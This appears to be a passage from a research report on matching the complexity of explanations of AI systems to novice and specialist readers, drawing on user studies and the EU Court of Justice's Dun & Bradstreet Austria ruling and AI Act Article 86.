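Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing the code to suit the reader. If the code gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of parts the reader finds easier, every rewriting that saves bits also keeps the interpretation cost the same or lowers it, and the parsimony criterion always holds. Neither reader in the invented example has such a code, since the interpretation cost rises for both. The guarantee depends on how well the designer knows the reader. Designers usually assume that sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical parts are easier, and a code that fits a specialist may rank parts wrongly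 for a novice.

### Readers with limited computing power

Even with a well-chosen code, the length of a description doesn't measure how long it takes to work out what the description implies. Gauderis and colleagues point out that standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing power, which is a poor model of a person. The rule about 99 facts was a mild example, since it was only one sentence long but slow to apply.

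Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give more extreme examples in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. One is a pseudorandom number generator, a short program that turns a small secret number, the seed, into a long sequence of digits. Anyone with the program and the seed has a complete and very short description of the sequence. To someone without the seed, the digits look random, and no practical amount of computation will reveal the pattern.

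Another of their examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a few fixed rules. A reader with unlimited computing power needs only the rules and the starting grid, because they determine everything that follows. A person cannot run the rules for thousands of steps in their head, but can learn that certain shapes, such as "gliders", keep their form and move across the grid. A list of these shapes and how they behave is redundant by standard description length, because the rules already imply it, but it may be the most useful part of the explanation for a person who wants to predict what happens next.

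The same could apply to a language model. Two short statements about how its parts work might imply much about its behaviour that no reader could derive. A longer explanation that spells out some of those consequences would then be better.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. They find the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a fixed limit on computation, then count only the information in the model and leave out whatever still looks random. The same data can therefore have different epiplexity for different observers. Gauderis and colleagues suggest that epiplexity could replace standard description length in their framework. So far, the observers in the measurements are neural networks, whose learning curves are easy to record. A version for people would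 have to account for their memory, prior knowledge and how much time they are willing to give.

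## Novices, specialists and explanations with adjustable detail

Nobody can yet calculate how much of an explanation a particular person will take in, but researchers can study how people respond to different amounts of detail. Some studies record which explanations readers prefer, some compare novices with specialists, and others let readers adjust the detail and observe what they do. Most of these studies collect ratings, which are better evidence of preference than of understanding.

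### Too simple, too complex or about right

Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, asked 280 people to rate explanations of a small neural network that sorted loan applicants into good and bad credit risks. Each explanation mentioned one, two or three features and took one of three forms:

- a plain explanation, such as "because the loan is large, the prediction is high risk";
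- a counterfactual explanation, such as "if the loan had been smaller, the prediction would have been low risk";
- a complex counterfactual explanation, which describes changes that would not have altered the output, such as "even if the loan were smaller and the applicant had savings, the prediction would still be high risk".

Each participant rated eight explanations of a single form. The table shows the share of positive answers.

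| Features mentioned | Understandable | Detailed enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 75% | about 35% |
| 2 | over 80% | about 50% |
| 3 | over 80%, slightly lower than for 2 | about 60% |

Explanations with two features were the most understandable, but more people were satisfied with the level of detail when there were three. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that medium complexity is best. They tested no explanations with more than three features, so the ratings for detail might have kept rising with longer ones.

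The peak at two features also combines three trends. With each added feature, plain explanations became more understandable, counterfactual ones stayed about the same, and complex counterfactual ones became less understandable. A designer who uses plain explanations would therefore choose three features rather than two.

Explanations with a single feature came last on all five rated qualities, which included accuracy, plausibility and satisfaction. The students in Lombrozo's study liked a single cause, but there one disease fully accounted for the alien's symptoms. People probably expect a lender to consider more than one fact, so a single reason may look incomplete. The participants only rated the explanations, and the researchers did not compare novices with experts.

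A second study of ratings, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski et al., 2025), analysed how 206 people rated 30 counterfactual explanations. Their satisfaction depended most on whether the suggested changes were feasible and whether they trusted the changes to work. It appeared to be independent of the explanations' complexity, which seems at first to contradict the idea of a best level.

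The scale for complexity ran from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), with the ideal at 0. A statistic that measures only a steady rise or fall will miss a peak in the middle of such a scale. Suppose five explanations have complexity ratings of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and satisfaction ratings of 2, 4, 6, 4 and 2. The correlation is zero, even though the complexity rating exactly determines the satisfaction rating. The real ratings had roughly this shape, with high satisfaction clustered near 0 and low satisfaction more common at both ends. The finding is therefore compatible with a best level of complexity in the middle, and it doesn't show that designers can ignore complexity.

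The middle depends on the reader. Some participants rated nearly all the explanations as complex, while others found the same ones simpler. Domnich and colleagues grouped participants by their rating habits, and the groups differed in experience with machine learning (p = 0.030) and in medical background (p = 0.016). But neither difference would be significant after a strict correction for the six characteristics they tested, which would require a p-value below about 0.008.

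### What specialists choose

Eight professional sleep scorers took part in a more realistic study by Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*. Scorers mark arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in overnight recordings of brain activity, breathing, pulse and movement. A neural network suggested where arousals began. To explain a suggestion, the program displayed the ten most relevant signals and put a dot on every data point whose attribution score exceeded a threshold.

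The threshold had three settings, and a lower threshold produced more dots. Six scorers preferred the medium setting, two preferred the detailed one and none chose the brief one. All eight had worked in sleep diagnostics for at least four years, but this experience did not lead them to prefer the brief setting. However, medium was the middle of three options, and the scorers might have preferred a different level of detail if the thresholds had been different. The results do not show whether anyone scored better at one setting than at another.

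Scorers generally took longer with explanations. When the network's suggestions were available from the start, scorers took a median of 36 minutes with explanations and 18 without. When they first scored a recording unaided and then used the network to check it, the medians were 66 and 38 minutes. One scorer said that the work "went much faster" with explanations. That scorer was 1.5 times as fast with explanations as without them when suggestions were available from the start, but only about half as fast when checking.

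Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, compared ten machine-learning novices with ten experts. All of them used DashAI, a program for training models without writing code, and worked with the same three explanations: a chart of how the output changes with one feature, a ranking of features by how much the model's accuracy drops when their values are shuffled, and an attribution for a single prediction.

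At least 80% of the participants completed each task. The novices rated the explanations more highly than the experts did (p = 0.082). If the two groups did not really differ, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8 times in 100. Researchers usually require fewer than 5, so this is weak evidence of a difference. The experts were more critical of missing detail and incompleteness. Their complaints fit the field guide's advice to give specialists more detail, but Abarca and colleagues did not have a longer version, so we don't know whether one would have satisfied the experts or helped them find faults.

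DashAI's experts knew about machine learning, while the sleep scorers knew about sleep, and some of them had little or no experience with AI. Both groups wanted more than the minimum detail.

Readers also differ in what psychologists call need for cognition, the degree to which a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. A novice may have more of it than a specialist. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which people often went along with an AI's wrong suggestions unless the program made them stop and think. Such prompts helped people with a high need for cognition more than others. Long explanations also take effort, so the same people may gain the most from them. If the experts in a study have a higher need for cognition than the novices, some of their preference for detail may come from that trait rather than their expertise.

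### A slider for complexity

Because language models can write several versions of a text in seconds, a designer could let readers set the level themselves. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, gave 16 people, most with a background in science or technology, a chatbot with a slider. The slider had five levels, each written by a language model for a different audience, from a college student to a senior researcher. Participants used it to learn about scientific topics they chose and knew little about, and also tried an ordinary chatbot.

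Thirteen of the 16 participants valued the flexibility. With the ordinary chatbot, seven ended up describing the level they wanted in their messages. When they moved the slider down, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted a shorter text. Ten thought the levels should be more distinct, and six of them could hardly tell level 1 from level 2 or level 4 from level 5.

Jargon, information and length do not always decrease together. For example, replacing a technical term with an explanation removes jargon but makes the text longer. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because debt payments would take up 52% of the applicant's income, above a limit of 43%, and because the applicant has missed two payments. Lenders call the share of income that goes to debt payments the debt-to-income ratio (DTI), and they call missed payments delinquencies. The table gives three ways to explain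 the refusal.

| Explanation | Words | Reasons given | Specialist terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| "DTI 0.52 against a cut-off of 0.43, and two delinquencies." | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| "Your debt payments are too high for your income." | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| "Your debt payments take up 52% of your income, and the bank's limit is 43%. You have also missed two payments." | 21 | 2 | 0 |

The first two explanations are almost equally short, but they suit different people. A loan officer can understand the first at a glance, but the applicant may not. The applicant can follow the second, but the loan officer would find it uninformative because it omits one reason and both figures. Novices who ask for a short explanation may want fewer ideas in everyday words, whereas specialists may want all the ideas in dense terms, without the basics. An applicant who wants both reasons in plain language needs an explanation twice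 as long.

This would explain how specialists can complain about missing detail and still want brevity. It also means a single length slider cannot serve both novices and specialists. Separate controls for the number of ideas and the vocabulary might work better. Panigrahi and August's participants were reading outside their own fields, so their responses are evidence mainly of what novices want. None of these studies tested both kinds of brevity with both kinds of reader.

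Language models also have trouble changing jargon, information and length in the right direction all at once. Panigrahi and August had several models released in 2025 each answer 98 scientific questions at five levels. They measured jargon by the share of words not on a list of 3,000 familiar words, information by the number of separate facts, and length by the number of characters. One model made its answers longer at every step for all 98 questions. But no model raised jargon at every step for more than 46% of the questions, or the number of facts for more than 43%. The best model raised all three at every step for 17% of the questions.

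That is much better than chance, since five texts in random order would rise steadily on one measure only one time in 120. Readers who move the slider up would still often get a longer text that is no more technical or informative. In one example, a model's answer at level 3 used the term "meta-reason", and its answer at level 4 was longer because it explained the term. With a wider range of audiences, from a child to an expert, the best model got all three measures right for 34% of the questions. Newer models may do better.

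### Guessing who the reader is

A slider lets readers choose the level of detail, but they may not know what they need. A program can instead estimate their expertise and adjust its answer. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) built a system that does this from the wording of a question and how the person types it, including pauses between keys and the number of corrections. Forty students asked a chatbot 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business, and rated their own expertise on each question from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert).

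How a user types helps the system estimate expertise when the wording is misleading. One student who claimed expert knowledge asked the chatbot to "tell me everything" about two methods of scheduling tasks on a computer. The system estimated from the words alone that the student was a novice, but changed its estimate to expert because the student typed the technical terms quickly and steadily.

| Basis for the estimate | Average error in levels |
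|---|---|
| Wording and typing | 0.40 |
| Wording only | 0.49 |
| Typing only | 0.79 |
| Best earlier method | 1.16 |

The comparison with the earlier method is less impressive than it looks. Just over half of the questions came from self-described novices, so a program that always answered "novice" would have had an average error of about 0.95. Park and colleagues' system still did much better than that, but it had the advantage of seeing ten earlier questions from the same person, along with that person's own ratings. It did worse when given examples from other people instead.

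Without such a history, the estimates can be unstable. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) had a language model estimate the questioner's expertise five times from the same question. Agreement between its estimates was 0.41 for one set of questions and 0.31 for another, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A novice can copy a question full of jargon from a website, so the wording may contain little information about the person who sent it. Cao and Huang therefore have the model first ask users about their knowledge. An average of 1.2 rounds of questions made its estimates nearly three times as accurate.

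In Park and colleagues' main study, students' average satisfaction rose from 3.71 to 4.36 out of 5 when the chatbot adjusted its answers to their expertise, using their own ratings rather than the system's estimates. In a follow-up, 16 of the students compared three answers to each of their earlier questions. On average, they rated answers for no particular level 3.59, answers for the level they had reported 4.01, and answers for the level the system had inferred 3.98. The last two did not differ significantly. Park and colleagues also gave the students a short quiz after each task, but they base their case for the adjusted answers on satisfaction.

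Readers may not be able to tell which audience a text was written for. In *Mind the Prompt* by Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), language models explained plans that assign jobs to robots and workers on a building site and a farm. The models wrote 72 explanations, each aimed at AI experts, specialists in a field such as finance, or non-experts. Five people with a background in computer science then tried to identify the intended audience.

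Raters identified the intended audience correctly 49.8% of the time for the building site and 62.4% for the farm. Random guessing among the three audiences would give 33.3%. Explanations for non-experts were the hardest to recognise, at 36.7% and 23.3%. The researchers asked for every combination of audience, tone, format and level of detail, so half of the texts for non-experts had a formal tone and half were highly detailed. These other requirements may partly explain why raters missed the intended audience.

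Readers also disagreed with the researchers about what counts as detailed. In a separate survey of 32 people, 19 received an explanation of the building plan that the model had written in high detail, and 12 of those 19 called it a summary. All 32 then received a new version with the level of detail, tone and format they chose, but this did not reliably improve their ratings. Fourteen rated its level of detail higher than before, 12 rated it lower and six gave the same score. The results for the farm were similar, with 14 higher and 10 lower.

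Most of these texts explain a scientific topic or a plan, and none explains the network that wrote it. Panigrahi and August had the models rewrite an existing report, so a researcher could check whether each simplified version was faithful to it. When a language model simplifies an account of its own workings, there is no such report to check against. A reader might find the simple version clear and the detailed version thorough even if neither describes what the network did. These studies show how people respond to adjustable text, but not whether a language model can explain itself at five levels.

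### When guidance gets in the way

Too much explanation may hinder specialists as well as waste their time. In research on teaching, Slava Kalyuga and colleagues described an expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners hinders advanced learners. A beginner in algebra usually learns more from a solution with every step written out than from searching for the solution alone, because the search uses up attention. A student who already knows the method learns more by solving problems, because they don't need the written steps but would still have to read them and match them to what they know.

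The same mechanism could apply to explanations of networks, but as in the calculation with the two flat buyers, only the parts that the reader already knows can be left out. A sleep scorer would gain nothing from a definition of an arousal, but could learn from being told which signals the network relied on. The most important overall were breathing and pulse, whereas professional guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain activity. Half of the scorers in Kraft and colleagues' study said that they had learned something new from the explanations.

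Kraft and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues, in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians the most and gave experienced ones no significant benefit. This pattern is weaker than a reversal, because the experienced clinicians were not worse off.

The closest thing to a reversal comes from Palod and colleagues' study of false trust, in which people judged whether a language model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems were right. Besides the arguments for an answer, or for and against it, some participants saw the model's full reasoning (the text it generated before answering), and others saw a short summary of it. Before each problem, participants said how familiar they were with it. The table gives the share of answers they judged correctly.

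| Shown with the answer | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it with more time" | "I cannot solve it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Short summary of the reasoning | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Full reasoning | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer did best with no explanation or a short summary, and at least 15 points worse with the full reasoning or with arguments on both sides. Everyone else did better with any explanation than with none. The expertise reversal effect predicts this pattern.

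People who thought they might solve the problem did 10 points better with the full reasoning than with the summary. A possible reason is that they knew enough to follow an argument but not enough to fill in what the summary left out. If so, the summary best suited readers who needed the least help because they could fill in the missing steps themselves.

Palod and colleagues chose participants who would find most of the problems too hard, so the figures for people who knew the answer probably come from few judgements. Participants also assessed their own familiarity, and those who claimed to know an answer had to write it down before they saw the model's, which gave them something to compare it with. The experiment measured immediate judgements, whereas the research on teaching measures what students can do later. The effect is a good reason to let specialists skip the basics, but there is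 still little evidence that longer explanations of networks harm them.

### Preferred explanations and better judgement

Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the model reached its answer, so their study can show whether people judge better with the explanations they prefer.

| Shown with the answer | Rated helpful | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
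|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Short summary of the reasoning | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People called the one-sided argument helpful most often, but they also accepted the most wrong answers with it. They called the full reasoning helpful least often, yet it tied with the two-sided arguments for the highest share of correct judgements. A designer who chose by ratings would therefore have picked the explanation that led people to accept the most wrong answers. That explanation also could not show how the first model had reached its answer, because a separate model had written it after the answer was fixed.

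These differences are small. Participants in each condition judged about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 58% and 54% is about four answers, and the main text gives no significance tests. Palod and colleagues write in their abstract that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this only for the one-sided argument. The full reasoning made people accept many more correct answers and about the same number of wrong ones.

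A rating of "helpful" may partly reflect that the reader was convinced. People had accepted 87% of the answers when they rated the full reasoning helpful and 36% when they rated it unhelpful, but they judged 56% of the answers correctly in the first case and 67% in the second. With arguments on both sides, the ratings were a better guide to accuracy, since people judged 64% of the answers correctly when they found the arguments helpful and 51% when they did not.

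Among the sleep scorers, too, high ratings did not come with better results. They rated the usefulness of the network's help at an average of 9.0 out of 10 with explanations and 7.4 without, and with explanations they trusted the network slightly more than their own scoring. Kraft and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which is 1 when a scorer marks every true arousal and nothing else. Against the consensus of the human scorers, the average F1 score was 0.57 both with and without the network's help. The help led scorers to find more true arousals but also to add more false ones.

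The scorers' agreement with the clinical records used to train the network did rise, from 0.42 to 0.56. When they used the network as a check, explanations raised their score relative to the network's own by about 30%. Some of that gain may come from differences between the recordings, because each condition used a different patient's recording.

The most enthusiastic scorer said the network had marked 95% of the arousals correctly. When this scorer checked two recordings with the network's help, they missed only one arousal in the consensus, but false marks rose from 156 to 236.

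## A refused phone contract: what the law counts as concise and intelligible

Unlike the sleep scorers, who could choose how much detail they saw, a customer refused by a company usually has to accept whatever explanation the company sends. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets requirements for that explanation. In February 2025, the EU's highest court interpreted those requirements in a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month.

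### The dispute

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a customer identified as CK. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused her a contract because an automated credit assessment had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments to other companies, had produced it. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The firm went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her anything more.

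The firm had told CK a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how the firm had arrived at the score. The firm provided nothing more. The City Council of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the decision but declined to do so because it thought the firm had done enough. CK challenged the council in Vienna's Administrative Court.

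That court saw clear signs that the short explanation was also untrue. The information CK received showed a very good credit standing, whereas the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who proposed that the firm disclose much more:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
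- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores the firm had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

### The wording of the GDPR

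Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that a company makes about a person solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. Article 12 requires the company to provide this information in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", in clear and plain language. The person can normally also ask for a human to intervene, give their own point of view and contest the decision.

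In CK's case, one firm calculated the score and another refused the contract. In their legal opinion *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain that the Court had ruled in 2023 that, in such an arrangement, a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it decisively.

The official translations differ on the word "meaningful". The Dutch version uses a word for "useful" and the Romanian version a word for "relevant", while the English and German words can mean either that information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The Court decided that these meanings complement one another, so a company's explanation must be both informative and intelligible.

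### A ceiling and a floor

The Court limited how complex an explanation can be. It held that neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step meets a company's duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. For a deep network, a list of the weights would fail however accurate it was. The limit applies to the explanation itself, so the judgment does not stop a company from enclosing the formula as well.

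At a minimum, the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release with no legal force, adds that the person must also be able to understand how the company used the data. The company must give this explanation even if the calculation is complicated. The Court based this minimum on the purpose of the right to an explanation, since people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it.

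The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful to the method used, and the "equal weighting" explanation was not. If the assessment sent to the operator differed from the one described to CK, the firm had to explain the difference.

The Court also said that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, one of the forms that Liedeker and colleagues asked people to rate. The Court did not adopt the expert's list and left the decision on CK's case to the Vienna court.

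Trade secrets can still limit what a customer receives. As a rule, Austrian law denied access if it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow this general exclusion. A company that considers the information secret must hand it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. For example, a judge might examine the whole formula and decide that the customer should receive only a short account of it.

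### One credit score explained in three ways

Suppose a credit agency uses a deep network that turns 40 facts about a person into a score out of 100, and a phone operator accepts anyone who scores at least 50. The average applicant scores 62, and one applicant scores 44. An attribution method divides the 18-point difference among the 40 facts.

| Fact | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Two late payments | −9 |
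| Moved four months ago | −6 |
| Short credit history | −5 |
| Sex | −2 |
| 13 other facts that lowered the score | −5 in total |
| 23 facts that raised the score | +9 in total |

The agency could send the customer all 40 facts and their effects. It could instead send a summary: "You scored 44 and needed 50. Two late payments, a recent move and a short credit history lowered your score most." Or it could run the network on altered data and report changes that would have led to a different result: "With no late payments and two years at your address, you would have scored 54."

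| Explanation | Facts named | Shows all the data used | Shows what would have led to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 40 | Yes | No |
| Three-factor summary | 3 | No | No |
| Statement of change | 2 | No | Yes |

The full list is neither a formula nor a description of every step, so the judgment does not expressly exclude it. But 40 positive and negative numbers are hard to call concise, and participants in the experiment on concepts overlooked many items when they had 32. The list can also mislead a careful reader. A customer who adds the 9 points for late payments back to 44 gets 53 and concludes that paying on time would have been enough. But if the network gives less credit for paying on time when the history is short, running it without the late payments might give only 48, which is still a refusal.

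The three-factor summary is easy to read, and the 37 facts it omits together add only 2 points out of 100. One of those facts is the customer's sex. Wendehorst and Dorffner note that Austrian law prohibits sex discrimination in access to goods and services offered to the public. The customer's sex may therefore be the most useful item on the list for someone who wants to contest the refusal, despite its small score. A designer who keeps only the largest scores will drop it, and neither entropy nor the Gini index would reflect the loss.

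The statement of change most resembles the Court's suggestion. It is true of the network, because the agency obtained it by running the network, and it gives the customer something specific to dispute if, for example, the payments were not late. But it leaves out the other 38 facts, and the judgment requires that the customer be able to understand which data the agency used. The agency also chooses which change to report and could avoid an embarrassing one. The Court referred to variation in the data "taken into account", which may mean more than a single example.

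To be safe, an agency could combine the summary and the statement of change with a plain list of the kinds of data used, including sex, and leave out the 40 numbers. This would be longer than either short explanation alone, but it would come closer to the legal minimum without the arithmetic that makes the full list hard to use.

### Separate duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has different rules for the two kinds of reader. It calls the developer of a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must give the deployer instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear, so that the deployer can interpret the system's output. agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that a deployer that has to explain a decision depends on this information.

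Article 86 gives the affected person the right to obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This explanation may therefore be selective, whereas the information the deployer receives must be complete. The division resembles Ras and colleagues' distinction between expert and lay users, although the Act classifies readers by role rather than knowledge. A small shop that buys a scoring system is a deployer even if nobody there can understand its instructions.

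Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person takes part, as long as the decision is based on the system's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right, so someone in CK's position would still rely mainly on the GDPR. Article 86 could help an applicant refused by a bank employee who had consulted a score.

The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. According to Dziennik.pl's *Bank oceni klienta dzięki AI. Algorytm sprawdzi Twoje dochody i historię płatności*, this may include a score that an agency passes to a telecoms company. In August 2026, the final guidelines on what counts as high-risk were not yet out, and Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, expected them by the end of the year.

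As of December 2026, Article 13 does not yet apply to credit scoring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not postpone Article 86. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, gives Article 86 no date of its own, so it applies from the default date of 2 August 2026.

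The right to an explanation is formally already in force, but it is doubtful whether a refused applicant can use it. Article 86 refers to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. Under another provision, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts a bank that uses an existing scoring system from Article 86 until someone significantly redesigns the system after December 2027. Public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. If a court enforced Article 86 sooner, deployers would have to give people explanations before providers had to give deployers the information to write them.

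### How short, and for whom?

The GDPR's provisions on form contain no measure of complexity, so a company has no number of factors, words or bits to aim for between a formula, which is too much, and "equal weighting", which was too little. The judgment also does not settle whether "intelligible" means intelligible to this customer or to an average one. Children are the only group of readers the GDPR mentions specifically, and it requires particular care with information addressed to them.

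The Court requires an explanation that the person can understand, but nobody has to check whether people do understand it. A company could test this with a simulation task, showing the explanation to a sample of customers and asking whether the applicant would have got the contract if they had made no late payments. Readers of the three-factor summary might well answer yes, which is wrong for the invented network.

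The hardest cases are simplifications such as the three-factor summary, which is true but may leave a reader thinking that no other factor counted. The requirement to describe what the company "actually applied" rules out a false account more clearly than an incomplete one. It is also unclear how the requirement applies to a surrogate. If a four-line rule reproduces a network's decisions for 95 of every 100 customers, a court would have to decide whether the rule describes the procedure applied to a customer in the 95, and what to do about the other five.

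Some researchers doubt that existing techniques can serve the law's purpose at all. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog post on research since the judgment, reports that a legal scholar in Poland calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and that three researchers in Germany argue that the most popular methods cannot show a person whether the decision was wrong. This matters for CK's purpose, because an attribution can faithfully report that late payments lowered a score by nine points without showing whether that deduction was reasonable.

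A supervisory authority is better placed than a customer to judge a simplified explanation. The GDPR allows it to demand all the information it needs for its work, so it could run the network and compare the results with what the company told people. It would still have to decide for itself how large a discrepancy makes a short explanation misleading.
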